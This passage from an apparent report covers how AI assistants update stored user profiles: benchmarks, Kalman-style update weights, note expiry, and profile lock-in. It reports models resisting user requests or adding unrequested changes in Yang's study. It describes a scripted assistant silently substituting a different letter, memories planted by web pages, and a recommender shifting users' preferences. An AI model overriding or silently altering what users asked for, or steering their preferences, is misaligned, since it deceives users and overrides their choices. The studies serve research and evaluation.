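A model could fail on HorizonBench because it can't find a few relevant conversations among thousands of turns, or because it finds them and doesn't draw the right conclusion. To separate these explanations, Li and colleagues took 200 questions and cut each history down to the conversations in which the user expressed the old preference, mentioned the life event or expressed the new preference. The typical history shrank to about 5,300 tokens. They then added one sentence in which the user stated the change.

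The table shows results for two much newer models. The last row is from a separate test. Each model was told to take notes on the relevant conversations and record changed preferences, and then it answered from its notes alone.

| What the model had to go on | GPT-6 Astra | Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|
| Full six-month history | 28.5% | 63.5% |
| Only the relevant conversations | 27.0% | 58.0% |
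| Relevant conversations and a sentence stating the change | 49.0% | 69.0% |
| The model's own notes on the relevant conversations | 21.5% | 42.0% |

Removing the irrelevant conversations didn't help either model, so the length of the history wasn't the main obstacle. Adding a sentence that stated the change in preference raised accuracy by 22 points for GPT-6 Astra and 11 points for Gemini 4 Argon. A paraphrase that never named the new preference worked almost as well, so the gain didn't come just from giving away the answer's wording. These gains are better evidence than the 2.7-point gap that the models fail to update their beliefs, because they come from comparing the same questions with and without a statement of the change the models otherwise had to infer.

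Still, GPT-6 Astra got half the questions wrong even after the user had stated the change. Those errors must have a cause other than missing the change, such as difficulty in telling which reply fits the preference. When Li and colleagues showed the two models one reply at a time and asked which preference it reflected, both chose the intended one for about 82% of replies. Gemini 4 Argon scored only 5.5 points higher with the sentence stating the change than with the full history, so missing the change may account for a fairly small part of its errors.

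The notes matter most for products because assistants that keep a profile usually answer from notes rather than full transcripts. Gemini 4 Argon's accuracy fell by 16 points when it had only its own notes. If a note-taker writes "moved to day shifts" but doesn't connect this with Ruth's evenings, the model that later reads the notes has even less information.

Searching the history didn't help either. Li and colleagues gave five models only the ten turns that best matched the question, by either shared keywords or similar meaning, and every model did worse than with the full history. Claude Opus 4.5's score on changed preferences fell from 52.1% to between 40% and 42%. Keyword search found the conversation about the life event for 18.5% of questions, while a random selection of the same size would have found it for 22.1%. A message about a new job shares few words with a question about dinner,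 so retrieval by similarity tends to miss the messages that would reveal an implied change.

All of this evidence comes from synthetic users. Language models wrote the conversations and invented both the events and the new preferences, so the "correct" answer is whatever the model generated. A real restaurant owner might still want stories after a fire. To check the generated answers, Li and colleagues showed people the old preference and the conversation about the event for 60 questions, and asked them to choose the new preference from five options. The majority of three annotators agreed with the generated answer 87% of the time, and all three agreed with it 70% of the time. Most of the changes are therefore reasonable guesses about what such a user would want. But the annotators were judging an invented character, so their agreement is not evidence of how real people change.

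On the 42 clearest questions, where all three annotators agreed with the generator, Gemini 4 Argon scored 76% with the full history, while GPT-6 Astra scored 33%. These figures are imprecise because the sample is small, but they suggest that some current models can handle many of the clear cases.

### Notes that expire with time

Some notes go out of date just because time passes, with no change for the user to report. "Has a job interview on 12 June" describes a plan until that date and a past event afterwards. An assistant needs only the current date to tell which it is.

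*Can Agents Keep Up with Time?* (2026) tested how models respond when users return to a conversation after a break. The day before an appointment, all 40 replies correctly treated it as upcoming. Thirty days after the appointment, 17 of the 40 matching replies still treated it as upcoming, even though the model had checked a clock. When models didn't check the clock, 31 of 32 replies contained the same mistake.

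In 116 cases, the model concluded in its written reasoning that the date had passed but still told the user to prepare for the appointment. So a model may recognise that a note is outdated without acting on that knowledge. According to Li and colleagues, STALE, another 2026 benchmark, separately tests whether a model recognises that something no longer holds, resists a question that assumes the old situation, and applies the new one in its reply.

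As in HorizonBench, stating the missing fact helped a great deal. When users specified the date to reason from, none of 69 replies treated the expired appointment as upcoming. Developers can therefore have ordinary software compare dates and rewrite the note before it reaches the model. This does not work for preferences, because nobody knows in advance when they will change.

### Recording changes that never happened

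An assistant that is quick to revise its profile will miss fewer changes but record more that never happened. Sometimes the false preference comes from the assistant's own suggestion. In a case from *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (2026), an assistant suggests audiobooks read by their authors instead of by celebrities. The user never accepts the suggestion, but the memory system records it as the user's preference. When the user later asks for another audiobook, all four agents in the test follow the false preference without checking.

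Buying something for another person can cause a similar error. *HabitusMem* (2026) tests this with a user who buys jasmine tea as a birthday gift for a sister and then asks what to pick up for themselves. The benchmark's correct answer is something completely new. But the user had said at the start that they had "really gotten into jasmine tea lately", so recommending it would be sensible. The paper acknowledges that this statement complicates the result. Tests of false updates need as much care as tests of missed ones, because a badly designed test can penalise a model for remembering correctly.

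Models can also infer too much from past behaviour. *PersEvalBench* (2026) describes a user who once skipped an expensive trip to Las Vegas, is now planning a child's birthday party, and says that budget isn't a concern. An assistant that looks for cheap options anyway is putting an inference from old behaviour ahead of what the user just said. It should clearly follow the current statement, at least for the party, but it shouldn't conclude that the user no longer cares about money in general.

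In other cases, the preference is still valid but doesn't suit the situation. *PairPref* (2026) tests how models handle this with pairs of scenarios that share a preference and a request but differ in circumstances, so that the model should follow the preference in one and set it aside in the other. Even when it sets the preference aside, the assistant should leave the stored note unchanged or, at most, add the exception to it.

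A system should accept a change more readily when changes are common. In Li and colleagues' survey of real people, a given preference changed after only about 8% of life events (0.175 × 2.6/6), and some of those changes were probably noise. But in HorizonBench itself, 59% of the questions are about preferences that have changed.

Suppose a system detects 80% of real changes and wrongly reports a change for 10% of unchanged preferences. If 59% of preferences have changed, 92% of the changes it reports will be real. If only 8% have changed, 41% will be real, so most of its revisions will be wrong. Training on HorizonBench could make this worse if it biases a model toward reporting changes. The benchmark wouldn't detect the problem, because its questions about unchanged preferences have no answer option that represents a false update.

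The assistant could ask the user instead, but asking can also be a mistake. *Adaptive Personalization Under Preference Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) counts it as an error when an assistant wrongly acts as though a user has changed position, and also when it asks about something the user has already answered. Asking is most useful when the evidence is mixed and the answer would affect many later replies. Suppose Ruth's assistant has recorded that she is vegetarian, and she asks how long to roast a chicken. She could be cooking for guests, so one short question would be better than deleting the note or assuming that nothing has changed.

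## How often a user model should be updated

An assistant should measure a lasting trait often but change its estimate only slightly each time. A yearly questionnaire should move the stored score nearly half of the way to the new score, while a single conversation should move it about 3% of the way at most. Facts and tastes can change suddenly, so an assistant should revise those in response to events, and ask the user when a wrong guess would be harmful.

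### Weighing a new reading against the stored score

Ruth's extraversion may drift from year to year, and every measurement of it contains error. Engineers face the same problem when they track an aircraft by radar. Their standard solution is the Kalman filter, which Rudolf Kalman published in 1960. For a single quantity, the filter takes only a few lines of algebra.

Let U be the uncertainty of the stored score, meaning its expected squared error, and let E be the error variance of the new reading. The assistant moves the stored score by a fraction K of the gap between the two. If their errors are unrelated, the expected squared error of the result is:

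(1 − K)² × U + K² × E

A small K keeps most of the old error, and a large K lets in most of the new one. The total is smallest when:

K = U / (U + E)

K is the best weight to give a new reading when updating the stored score. If the stored score and the new reading are equally uncertain, the assistant should set the updated score halfway between them. The uncertainty remaining after an update is (1 − K) × U, where U is the stored score's uncertainty before the update.

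Until the next reading, the uncertainty grows again because Ruth may change. If we set the variance of people's true scores to 1, and true scores at the two dates correlate at ρ, the uncertainty becomes:

ρ² × U + (1 − ρ²)

Over a very long time, ρ approaches zero and the uncertainty returns to 1. The old score is then no better than guessing the population average, so the stored score should also move slightly towards that average between readings.

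### A yearly questionnaire and a weekly conversation

The two cases below are illustrations, not estimates for a real product. Both assume that true scores a year apart correlate at .95. Schimmack's figures for the German panel imply .89 to .94, depending on the trait, while the American midlife study gave more than .99.

In the first case, Ruth fills in a questionnaire every year. Its reliability is .80, so its error variance is (1 − .80)/.80, or .25. Before the first questionnaire, the assistant has no information about her, so U is 1.

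| Questionnaire | Uncertainty before | Update weight | Uncertainty after |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1.00 | .80 | .20 |
| Second | .28 | .53 | .13 |
| Third | .22 | .46 | .12 |
| Long run | .20 | .44 | .11 |

The system by Nie and colleagues also lets the update weight fall as messages accumulate. The filter's weight falls at first too, but it levels off at .44 because Ruth can always change again. This level is lower for more stable traits. It would be .24 with a yearly correlation of .99 and .55 with a correlation of .90.

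In the second case, the assistant scores one conversation a week with a reliability of .27. The error variance is 2.7, more than ten times as large, and Ruth has had only a week to change, so the weight settles at about .026. If her stored score is 4.0 and the new evidence gives a score of 2.5, the questionnaire would lower the stored score to about 3.3, but the conversation only to 3.96.

Each conversation's influence halves about every six months, so the stored score works like an average over many months. Its uncertainty settles at .07, lower than the yearly questionnaire's even on the day Ruth fills it in. But if the assistant gave each conversation the questionnaire's weight of .44, the uncertainty would be .76, about the same as for a single questionnaire score from twelve years ago.

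A reliability of .27 is probably too high for text, since it matches the uncorrected figure for Reddit posts. The corrected figure for all 26 dimensions is .04, which would give a weight of .008 and an uncertainty of about .19. For the Big Five it is .013, which would give a weight of .004 and an uncertainty of about .32. At either reliability, the yearly questionnaire is clearly better.

The filter also assumes that errors are unrelated from week to week. Errors will be related if the scoring method makes the same mistake about Ruth every time, or if the assistant's answers influence what she writes. The filter treats the whole trait as drifting, too. If about two thirds of it stays fixed, as in the German panel, old readings remain more informative than these figures suggest.

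Some existing systems already adjust the weight to the evidence. Shen and colleagues decide how much one session should change the long-term record with this formula:

weight = (1 − e^(−n)) × √(1 − H)

Here n is the number of turns that contained usable evidence, so greetings, typos and other uninformative turns don't count. H is 0 when the evidence clearly favours one hypothesis about the user and 1 when all hypotheses are equally likely. One usable turn with an H of .9 gives a weight of .20, and five turns with an H of .5 give .70. In one dataset the system skipped 49% of turns, and when the researchers made it use all of them, its accuracy at predicting which answer users would choose fell from 61% to 51%.

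Unlike the Kalman weight, this weight doesn't depend on how much information the system already has about the user, so a clear session counts as much after two years as in the first week. That may be reasonable for tastes, which can change quickly, but a weight of .70 would be far too high for a trait.

### Measuring twice now or again next year

A developer who can give each user only two questionnaires has to decide when to give them. A fresh score with a reliability of .80 explains 80% of the variance in people's true scores. If true scores correlate at .95 over a year, the same score explains .80 × .95², or 72%, a year later, a drop of about 8 percentage points.

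Averaging two questionnaires taken now gives a score with a reliability of .89. A year later, that score still explains 80% of the variance in true scores, as much as one new questionnaire would. Taking both now gives better accuracy in the first year, but taking one now and one a year later gives better accuracy in the second. Averaged over the two years, taking both now explains 80% of the variance and spacing them a year apart explains 79%.

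For an adult's traits, a noisy profile can be as serious a problem as an old one. Two questionnaires taken a few weeks apart would help more than two taken on the same afternoon, when the same mood would affect both. A gap of a few weeks would avoid most of this shared effect while leaving little time for the trait itself to change.

Tests of personalized systems also suggest that much of the benefit comes from the first measurement of the user. *WASP* (Xie, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that turns a user's writing into small adjustments to a language model's weights. On product reviews, the score for overlap between the model's text and what each user actually wrote was .279 without personalization, .329 with adjustments based only on the user's first batch of reviews, and .336 when the system kept updating. For research abstracts, though, updating added slightly more than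 the first batch had. Neither result is evidence that the users changed, since more data would improve the estimate even for a user who stayed the same.

### Telling a sudden change from a surprise

The Kalman filter assumes that people change gradually. Suppose Ruth became withdrawn within a month, and her true extraversion fell from 4.0 to 2.5. With a weekly weight of .026, her stored score would still be about 3.3 six months later. A larger weight would correct the score sooner, but it would also lower the score after every bad week.

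One solution is to raise the uncertainty only for the part of the profile that has started to predict poorly. *PEARL* (2026) describes a small model that tracks its prediction errors for each user, raises its uncertainty about the features where errors are unexpectedly high, and keeps it low for the rest. In the Kalman filter, resetting the uncertainty of Ruth's extraversion to 1 would raise the next questionnaire's weight from .44 to .80, without changing what the assistant has stored about her conscientiousness.

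The assistant still has to decide whether an unexpected rating is evidence that the user's taste has changed. *Not Yet in the Profile* (Kim, Shah and Wang, 2026) examined people who gave a low rating to a book in a genre they usually liked. In 64% of cases, the same person rated another book in that genre 4 or higher within the next ten interactions. After a high rating, the figure was 78%. The other 22% probably includes people who read something else for a while, so the 14-point difference is a better guide to how much a low rating reveals than the 64% alone. A low rating is therefore only weak evidence that a taste has changed.

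A surprise can also mean that the profile was too broad. In an example from the same paper, a fantasy fan rates a fantasy drawing guide 3 out of 5, then gives a fantasy novel 5 and another drawing guide 3. The reader still likes fantasy but doesn't care for drawing guides. Kim and colleagues' system keeps such open questions in a separate buffer until later behaviour settles them. The model that answers the user is never given the contents of this buffer.

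The amount of evidence needed to update a user model depends on how common changes are. In the earlier example, where 8% of preferences had changed, one alarm meant a 41% chance of a real change. A second independent alarm would raise this to 85%, and a third to 98%.

*RGMem* (Tian, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that revises a summary only after several pieces of evidence about the same thing have accumulated. The system worked best with a threshold of three. Lower thresholds let in too much noise, and higher ones left the profile out of date. The pieces of evidence should come from different days, though.

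Another safeguard is to limit how much a profile can change in one revision. The system in *Learning Dynamic User Personas from Implicit Interaction Streams via Iterative Refinement* (2026) revises only the attributes that led to a wrong prediction, and if the proposed change is very large, it blends the new version with the old. This prevents one odd message from rewriting the profile. But the profile also takes longer to catch up when the user really has changed a lot, so the rule is a poor one for facts. If Ruth says she has moved to Leeds, the assistant should replace her old location, not blend it with the new one.

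### When to ask the user

Suppose the probability that a note is out of date is p, and acting on it would then cost the user L. If the assistant relies on the note without asking, the expected cost is p × L. Asking has a cost too, c, because it takes the user's time and may annoy her. If she answers accurately, asking removes the risk of a mistake, so the assistant should ask when:

p × L > c

An assistant has noted that Ruth "wants short answers", but she has just moved to day shifts and no longer reads everything on her phone between patients. In the survey by Li and colleagues, roughly 8% of related preferences changed after an event, so we can use 8% as the chance that the note is out of date. We can also count the burden of asking her a question as 1 unit of harm. If she asks for a summary of a television episode, an answer that is too short might do 3 units of harm. The expected harm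 is 0.24, less than that of asking, so the assistant should answer briefly. If she asks whether she can take two medicines together, a missing warning might do 100 units of harm. The expected harm is 8, so the assistant should ask whether she wants the full list of warnings, unless including them would burden her less than the question.

*Remembered as Brief* (2026) reports that stored preferences such as "keep it brief" can make assistants leave out information that a user needs for a decision, without mentioning the omission. A web page or email can also plant a preference that isn't the user's own. In tests where the right choice depended on the user's values, two models picked an option without explaining the trade-off in 80% to 95% of answers after a preference was planted, and in none when their memory was neutral.

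The value of p also depends on how large a change has to be to matter. The 8% is the share of ratings that moved by at least three points on the survey's seven-point scale. By the same calculation, about 23% moved by two points or more, and about 3% by four or more. These figures exclude events after which only one rating or all six moved.

The assistant should usually ask about a note when it is about to affect a response, rather than when the life event happens. If Ruth's profile contained 50 notes related to her new shifts, about four would be out of date, and checking all 50 would waste most of her answers. When the evidence is already overwhelming, such as a 98% chance that a preference has changed, the assistant should normally update the note without asking and let her correct it.

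### Fixed schedules and triggers

A system can measure a user's traits again at fixed intervals or wait for a sign that something has changed. Engineers have compared the two approaches for quantities that drift at random. *Sampling of the Wiener Process for Remote Estimation over a Channel* (Sun, Polyanskiy and Uysal-Biyikoglu, 2017) credits Åström and Bernhardsson with first showing that measuring after a large enough change can be more accurate than measuring on a schedule.

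Suppose a score follows a random walk, and the variance of its drift grows by 1 each year. If we measure it once a year, the expected squared error rises from 0 to 1 before each new measurement and averages 1/2. If we instead measure only when the score has moved by 1 from its last measured value, we still measure once a year on average, but the average squared error is 1/6. The error is smaller because we measure more often when the score is moving quickly. Sun and colleagues proved that this threefold advantage holds when measurements are infrequent or arrive almost immediately.

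The trigger works this well only because something observes the score continuously and without error, and an assistant can't observe extraversion that way. Ruth can observe her own extraversion better, but people tend to overlook gradual changes in themselves. Sun and colleagues also showed that if we must choose measurement times without seeing how the score moves, only the age of the last measurement matters, and a regular schedule is best when delays are negligible. Regular checks therefore suit traits, whose changes are seldom obvious, and triggers suit facts, which users often mention.

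People's traits partly return to their long-run level, so they don't follow a pure random walk either. *Sampling and Remote Estimation for the Ornstein-Uhlenbeck Process through Queues* (2019) studies such a process and finds that the best policy is again to measure once the gap passes a threshold. An assistant's position is closer to the harder case, in which the measurements themselves are noisy. *Performance Bounds for Sampling and Remote Estimation of Gauss-Markov Processes* (Ornee and Sun, 2021) shows how noise increases the error but leaves the best strategy for further research.

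Tian and colleagues used part of a benchmark with simulated users to compare three ways of updating profiles. The table shows how accurately each version answered and how much text it processed.

| When the system updates | Accuracy | Input tokens |
|---|---|---|
| After every new observation | 53.7% | 384,000 |
| At fixed intervals, rewriting the whole profile | 49.0% | 238,000 |
| After enough evidence on one subject | 65.3% | 295,000 |

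Triggered updates did better than scheduled ones, but some of the difference may come from what each version rewrote. The scheduled version rewrote the whole user model, while the triggered version revised only the parts with new evidence. A fairer test would limit the scheduled updates to those parts too.

The triggered version was also slow to respond to gradual change. When a simulated user's preferences shifted slowly, the profile stayed close to the old one for almost 400 turns and then switched within about 70. After an abrupt reversal, it adapted fully in fewer than 200 turns.

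Xie and colleagues' system decides when to update by keeping a running total of how poorly the personalized model predicts the user's writing compared with an unpersonalized one. After each batch of messages, worse predictions raise the total and better ones lower it, though never below zero. The system updates when the total reaches a threshold, so a single odd message usually won't trigger an update, but a lasting change eventually will. With a threshold of 1, for example, batches that contributed 0.4, −0.3, 0.5 and 0.6 would bring the total to 0.4, 0.1, 0.6 and 1.2, and the fourth would trigger an update.

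Lowering the threshold led to more updates but raised the overlap with users' own writing only from .369 to .371. The overlap for the unpersonalized model was .339. This suggests the extra updates brought little benefit on these tasks. Xie and colleagues didn't compare the trigger with a fixed schedule that used the same number of updates.

*UserGPT Technical Report* (2026) proposes combining immediate updates for events such as a new address with periodic updates, for example weekly, for gradual drift. Weekly updates are reasonable for traits too, provided that each update changes the stored score very little.

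### How long each kind of note should last

Even with good triggers, an assistant will miss some changes, so each note also needs a date after which the assistant checks it before relying on it. Many systems instead use a half-life, so confidence in a memory falls until something renews it. *Fortunate Recall* (2026) uses half-lives of 19 days for facts about a user's identity, 6 days for preferences and habits, and 4 days for practical arrangements. *Springdrift* (2026) uses a default half-life of 30 days for any stored fact and keeps the original record.

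Such short half-lives may help a system choose which memories to retrieve, since recent ones are more often relevant. But they are far too short for estimating whether a memory is still true. With a yearly correlation of .95, a trait score takes nearly seven years to lose half of its explanatory value. Under the 30-day rule, confidence in the same score would fall below 2% in six months.

In 2009, Yehuda Koren dealt with a similar problem in a system for predicting Netflix users' film ratings. Koren argued against discarding old ratings or simply giving them less weight, because this also throws away information about tastes that haven't changed. The system instead modelled each user's lasting tendencies separately from gradual drift and from effects that lasted a single day.

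Keeping everything can also make a user model less accurate. Wang and colleagues asked 14 language models to predict which interests users would post about next, and all of them recognized continuing interests much better than new ones. New interests are harder for anyone to predict, but the models also kept predicting interests that users had dropped. Revising the existing profile with each new batch of posts worked better than starting afresh or giving the model the long history.

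It helps to decide, when saving a note, how long it should last. *Jarvis* (2026) describes a voice assistant that gives each profile entry a validity period. For example, "I usually spend forty dollars" goes into the profile, while "only sixty tonight" stays with that evening's task. Only an explicit correction can replace an entry, which prevents false updates but makes the assistant miss any change the user doesn't announce.

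The table combines these ideas with the evidence on how people change. The studies support the second column, but the triggers and time limits are judgements, because no study has tested them on real users over several years. They are also only defaults, because the same kind of information can be lasting for one user and temporary for another (*Some Memories Must Fade*, 2026). When a time limit passes, the assistant should check the note before relying on it, and keep the original with its date.

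| Kind of content | Evidence of drift | Sensible trigger (judgement) | Sensible expiry (judgement, except for dated plans) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts, such as a job or address | Can change in a day, with no useful average rate | The user mentions a change or an event that implies one | A dated plan expires on its date; check other changeable facts after a year if a mistake would be costly |
| Tastes, such as food or answer length | About 8% of related preferences moved a lot after an event, including noise, in one sample of mostly young adults | A relevant life event, or three surprises on different days | Six months for specific interests, a year or two for long-standing habits |
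| Values | Noise-free correlation of roughly .65 to .82 over twelve years; less stable in young adults | A decision in which two important values conflict | Three to five years, or two for users under 30 |
| Broad traits | Noise-free correlation of about .9 or higher over one year in adults; much less stable in teenagers | Predictions that keep failing over several months | Two to three years, or one for users under 25 |
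| Moods | Vary from hour to hour, although weekly averages are highly repeatable | Every conversation | The end of the day |

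## Whether a fixed profile holds users to a past self

An outdated profile can make an assistant give worse answers and misread how a user has changed. It is much less clear whether it also pulls people back towards who they used to be. Experiments have found that assistants and targeted advertisements can shift people's choices and self-descriptions within minutes, but nobody has followed users long enough to find out whether an old profile slows or reverses a lasting change.

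Suppose Ruth has become less outgoing, but her profile still lists her extraversion as 4.0 out of 5. When she asks what to do on her day off, the assistant suggests a quiz night and a group hike. She picks the quiz night, and the assistant takes this as evidence that she likes company. The argument that this process, profile lock-in, holds people to a past self has four premises:

1. Some profiles are out of date.
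2. An assistant's answers follow the profile.
3. The answers affect what users see, choose or believe about themselves.
4. The assistant treats the resulting behaviour as confirmation of the profile.

If all four are true, the profile will slow or undo changes in the user.

The harm depends on how Ruth responds to the suggestions. If she ignores them and stays at home, she has only had poor service. If she reluctantly goes to the quiz, she is as withdrawn as before, but the assistant also has biased evidence about her. The profile has changed Ruth herself only if going out makes her more sociable or she starts to think of herself as outgoing again.

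### Outdated profiles and the answers they lead to

Out-of-date profiles are easy to find. Illingworth (2026), in *Your AI Is Still Obeying a Rule You Forgot*, describes telling an AI tool to collect only peer-reviewed research. Much of the most useful work on AI in education then began to appear as preprints and white papers, which the tool left out for months. It never showed an error, and the only sign of a problem was that colleagues kept sending papers it should have found. Here the field had changed more than the person had, but the tool served the person just as poorly.

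Most entries in a fairly recent profile are accurate. In the survey behind HorizonBench, only about 8% of preferences related to a life event changed a lot after it. Following the profile therefore helps most users most of the time, and only the minority of entries that are wrong can hold users to a past self.

*When History Overrides Intent* (Yang, 2026) provides the best evidence that answers follow an old picture of the user. Six language models each advised a simulated executive who had removed a senior employee, Alex, four months earlier. Over ten rounds of conversation, the executive leaned towards one view of that decision, then asked for something that contradicted that view. In one version, the executive maintained that removing Alex had been right and then asked for an email offering Alex the job back.

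When Yang made the same requests without an earlier conversation, the five models tested this way fulfilled all 130. After the conversation, the six models fulfilled only 197 of 270. GPT-5.5 wrote the text all 45 times, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote it only 4 times because it usually asked the executive to explain or reconsider first. Of the texts the models wrote, 36% contained changes nobody had requested, such as an added apology.

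A model can have access to a user's history without acting on it. When the executive asked for an opinion, 268 of 270 replies, including all 45 from GPT-5.5, took a position that drew on the earlier conversation. So whether a model overrides a request probably depends on how its developers trained it, and newer models may behave differently.

The experiment is also only loosely comparable to a stored profile, because Yang didn't test memory that carries over between sessions. The models had helped form the executive's original view, so they may have been defending their own advice. The executive gave no reason for the reversal, and a careful human assistant might have asked for one too. Kimi K2.6 and GLM-5 mostly resisted rehiring Alex and rarely resisted ruling it out, which suggests a bias against rehiring. Claude resisted in both directions, so its behaviour fits lock-in better.

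### Whether answers change choices and self-image

Yang also tested how people react when an assistant departs from their instructions. 360 people in the United States played an investor who had written a letter in support of a start-up. After another investor pulled out, they decided to withdraw and asked an assistant for a cancellation letter. Yang had scripted the assistant's replies.

For one group, the assistant wrote the cancellation letter they had requested, and 53 of 60 people sent it. For a second group, it wrote a letter that only suspended the investment, without pointing out the difference, and 45 of 60 sent it. Eleven of those 45 still said afterwards that they wanted to cancel. The second group didn't feel that the assistant had questioned their decision any more than the first group did.

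Intentions changed less than actions. By the end, 70% of people who had received the substituted letter preferred to suspend the investment, compared with 43% of those whose assistant had done what they asked. All 360 had chosen to withdraw as part of the scenario, so many may not have felt strongly about it. Someone who had really left a job or a religion would probably be harder to sway. When the assistant openly questioned the decision, people were less likely to send any letter, but mentioning specific details from the earlier conversation made no detectable difference. The experiment is good evidence that an assistant's answers can change what people do, but not that knowing their past gives it extra influence.

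Research on advertising provides better evidence that feedback about oneself matters. *An Audience of One* (Summers, Smith and Reczek, 2016) found that people adjust their view of themselves to match an advertisement if they think the advertiser chose it because of their own behaviour. In one experiment, 188 students browsed the web for ten minutes and then all saw the same advertisement for a restaurant with "sophisticated" food (Ohio State University, *Targeted online ads can actually change how you view yourself*, 2016). Students who believed that the advertisement reflected their browsing were more likely to say it implied they had sophisticated tastes, and more likely to want a discount voucher, than students who believed it reflected their age and gender. In another experiment, an advertisement for a green product made people more likely to donate to an environmental cause.

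The advertisement seems to work as a label. The Conversation's *Online ads know who you are but can they change you too* compares this effect with a classic finding that calling people charitable after they donate makes them more likely to donate again. *Through the Looking-Glass* (2024) makes a similar point about algorithmic feedback in general, which affects people's self-image more when they think it reflects their personality or interests than when they attribute it to outside circumstances.

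The label has to be plausible, though. Advertisements for outdoor products had no effect on people who weren't interested in the outdoors. This requirement may not protect users from an outdated profile, because the profile describes what they used to be like. Ruth thought of herself as outgoing for years, so she may find that label easier to believe than one picked at random.

Conversations with an assistant can also change how people describe themselves. In a study by Li, Song and colleagues (2026), *AI-exhibited Personality Traits Can Shape Human Self-concept through Conversations*, 92 people chatted with GPT-4o for about nine minutes on average. They rated themselves on 20 traits before and after the chat, and GPT-4o completed the same scale. Among people who discussed personal topics, self-ratings moved towards the model's, and they moved further in longer conversations.

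People who enjoyed the chat more also moved further, so a good mood may have caused part of the shift by raising their ratings on positive traits. The second measurement came straight after the chat, so it is unclear whether the effect lasted. The model also drew people towards its own personality rather than their past selves, so it would hold Ruth to her past only if it imitated her old profile.

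Personalization had little effect on most outcomes in the five-day Google DeepMind trial. Akbulut and colleagues found that people felt closer to the model and rated it as more useful over time, whether or not it was personalized. Personalization didn't detectably change people's belief in their own abilities. After the first session, people with personalized models were about 0.4 SD less inclined to take the advice. The version with a memory had no stored information about them yet, so its instructions may have caused the difference. In a separate task later, people who had used that version accepted slightly more of an AI's plausible suggestions, but no more of its impossible ones. All the profiles were new, and the trial didn't test whether people became more like their profiles.

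People may even move away from a description they dislike. According to self-verification theory, people want others to see them as they see themselves. *Rewriting the Self* (2026) uses this theory to discuss why AI-written statements that people don't identify with can seem eerie and threaten their autonomy. Brown (2026), in *Recommended Selves*, imagines Farah, a progressive Muslim whose social media feed is full of posts for conservative Muslim women. Farah concludes that she must be behaving like a conservative, and makes more effort to see her progressive friends. But the system may only have picked posts that were popular in her neighbourhood.

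Recommendations can also help people notice a change, because a system that learns from behaviour can sometimes detect something a person hasn't yet put into words. Brown cites the journalist Ellie House, who realized she was bisexual after Netflix kept suggesting series with lesbian storylines or bisexual characters.

How firmly someone has decided probably matters too. *Understanding Fortunetelling with Large Language Models in China* (2026) found that AI fortune-telling mostly reinforced what people were already inclined to do. One user put off resigning after the model's answer matched their existing worries. An old profile might likewise have more influence on someone hesitating over a change than on someone who has already made it.

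### How behaviour comes to confirm the profile

When someone keeps choosing the same kind of thing, they may prefer it, or earlier exposure may have shaped the choice. Li, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, apply this point from media research to AI assistants, whose previous replies may partly shape a user's next request. They suggest that assistants could create tighter feedback loops than social media, because they write new text for each user and can carry a mistaken assumption from one session to the next. They present this as a hypothesis.

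Behaviour is also hard to interpret. Brown points out that someone who spends twelve seconds on a video may have enjoyed it, hated it or looked away to talk to their spouse. Ruth's evening at the quiz is just as ambiguous, since both of the assistant's suggestions involved company.

Unlike a video feed, an assistant lets users explain themselves easily. If Ruth writes that she would rather stay in, that can end the loop, because current models usually handle a stated change well. Lock-in is therefore most likely when the change is gradual and the user hasn't noticed it or doesn't think to mention it.

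*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) simulated users who gradually adopted preferences that they expected the recommender to satisfy. One recommender maximized immediate engagement and another maximized long-run engagement. Both moved users towards preferences that were easier to satisfy, but the long-run recommender moved them much further. It scored higher on engagement (7.49 against 5.71), but its choices scored close to zero when judged by users' initial preferences (−0.08 against 1.99).

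Carroll and colleagues designed their simulation to reward shifting users' preferences, so it shows only that such a feedback loop is possible. The simulated system also moved users away from their past preferences. A feedback loop keeps people's preferences fixed only if the system keeps steering them towards its earlier estimate of those preferences, as an assistant that follows a stored profile might.

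### A simple model of lock-in

We can use a small model to see how large the effect would be if all four premises were true. Let v be Ruth's true extraversion and p the score in her profile. Her behaviour is a mixture of the two, because she follows some of the assistant's suggestions:

behaviour = (1 − s) × v + s × p

Here s is the share of her behaviour that comes from the profile. Each week, the assistant moves the profile towards her behaviour by the update weight K, and Ruth moves towards the profile at a rate m:

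change in p = K × (behaviour − p) = K × (1 − s) × (v − p)

change in v = −m × (v − p)

Ruth and the profile move towards each other until they meet. The ratio between their movements is the same every week, so the share of Ruth's change that the profile undoes is:

share undone = m / (m + K × (1 − s))

Suppose Ruth's extraversion has fallen from 4.0 to 2.5, but her profile still lists 4.0. If half of her behaviour comes from the profile (s = .5), she behaves like someone who scores 3.25. With K = .026, the weight for a weekly conversation, the profile falls by about 0.020 points in the first week. With m = .005, Ruth's extraversion rises by about 0.008 points in the same week. The two scores eventually meet at about 2.9, which reverses 28% of the original fall in her extraversion.

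The gap halves in about nine months. It would take a year if the profile affected Ruth's behaviour but not her personality (m = 0). A profile that changes its user therefore becomes accurate sooner, and a developer who checked only accuracy would count this as an improvement.

Noisy scores make lock-in worse because the best protection against noise is a small update weight, which also keeps the old profile in place for longer. The table uses the same update weights and the same s and m as the earlier analysis of weekly conversations.

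| Reliability of one conversation's score | Best weight against noise (K) | Undone after two years | Undone eventually |
|---|---|---|---|
| .27 | .026 | 24% | 28% |
| .04 | .008 | 34% | 56% |
| .013 | .004 | 37% | 71% |

A weight of .44 would reduce the eventual share to 2%, but the stored score would then be mostly noise.

The assistant couldn't solve this by subtracting its own influence. If s were known to be .5, it could calculate from a behaviour score of 3.25 that Ruth's true score was 2.5. But the calculation would also double any error in the behaviour score. The best weight for such noisy evidence is only about .013, so the profile would move just as slowly as before. To catch up faster, the assistant needs evidence that the profile hasn't influenced.

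All of these percentages depend on m, which is invented. If m were .0005, the profile would undo only 4% of Ruth's change. If she reacted like Farah and moved away from the profile at the same rate (m = −.005), her change would grow by about 60%.

The model also leaves out whatever caused the change. If Ruth became quieter because of an exhausting job, the job will keep drawing her towards 2.5. As long as the profile keeps updating, it will eventually reach 2.5 too, so lock-in only delays the change. A profile that never updates would permanently prevent part of the change. If the job's pull were ten times as strong as the profile's, that part would be one eleventh. With no continuing cause, a profile that never updates would eventually undo the whole change, though it would take nearly three years to undo half.

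### The missing long-term evidence

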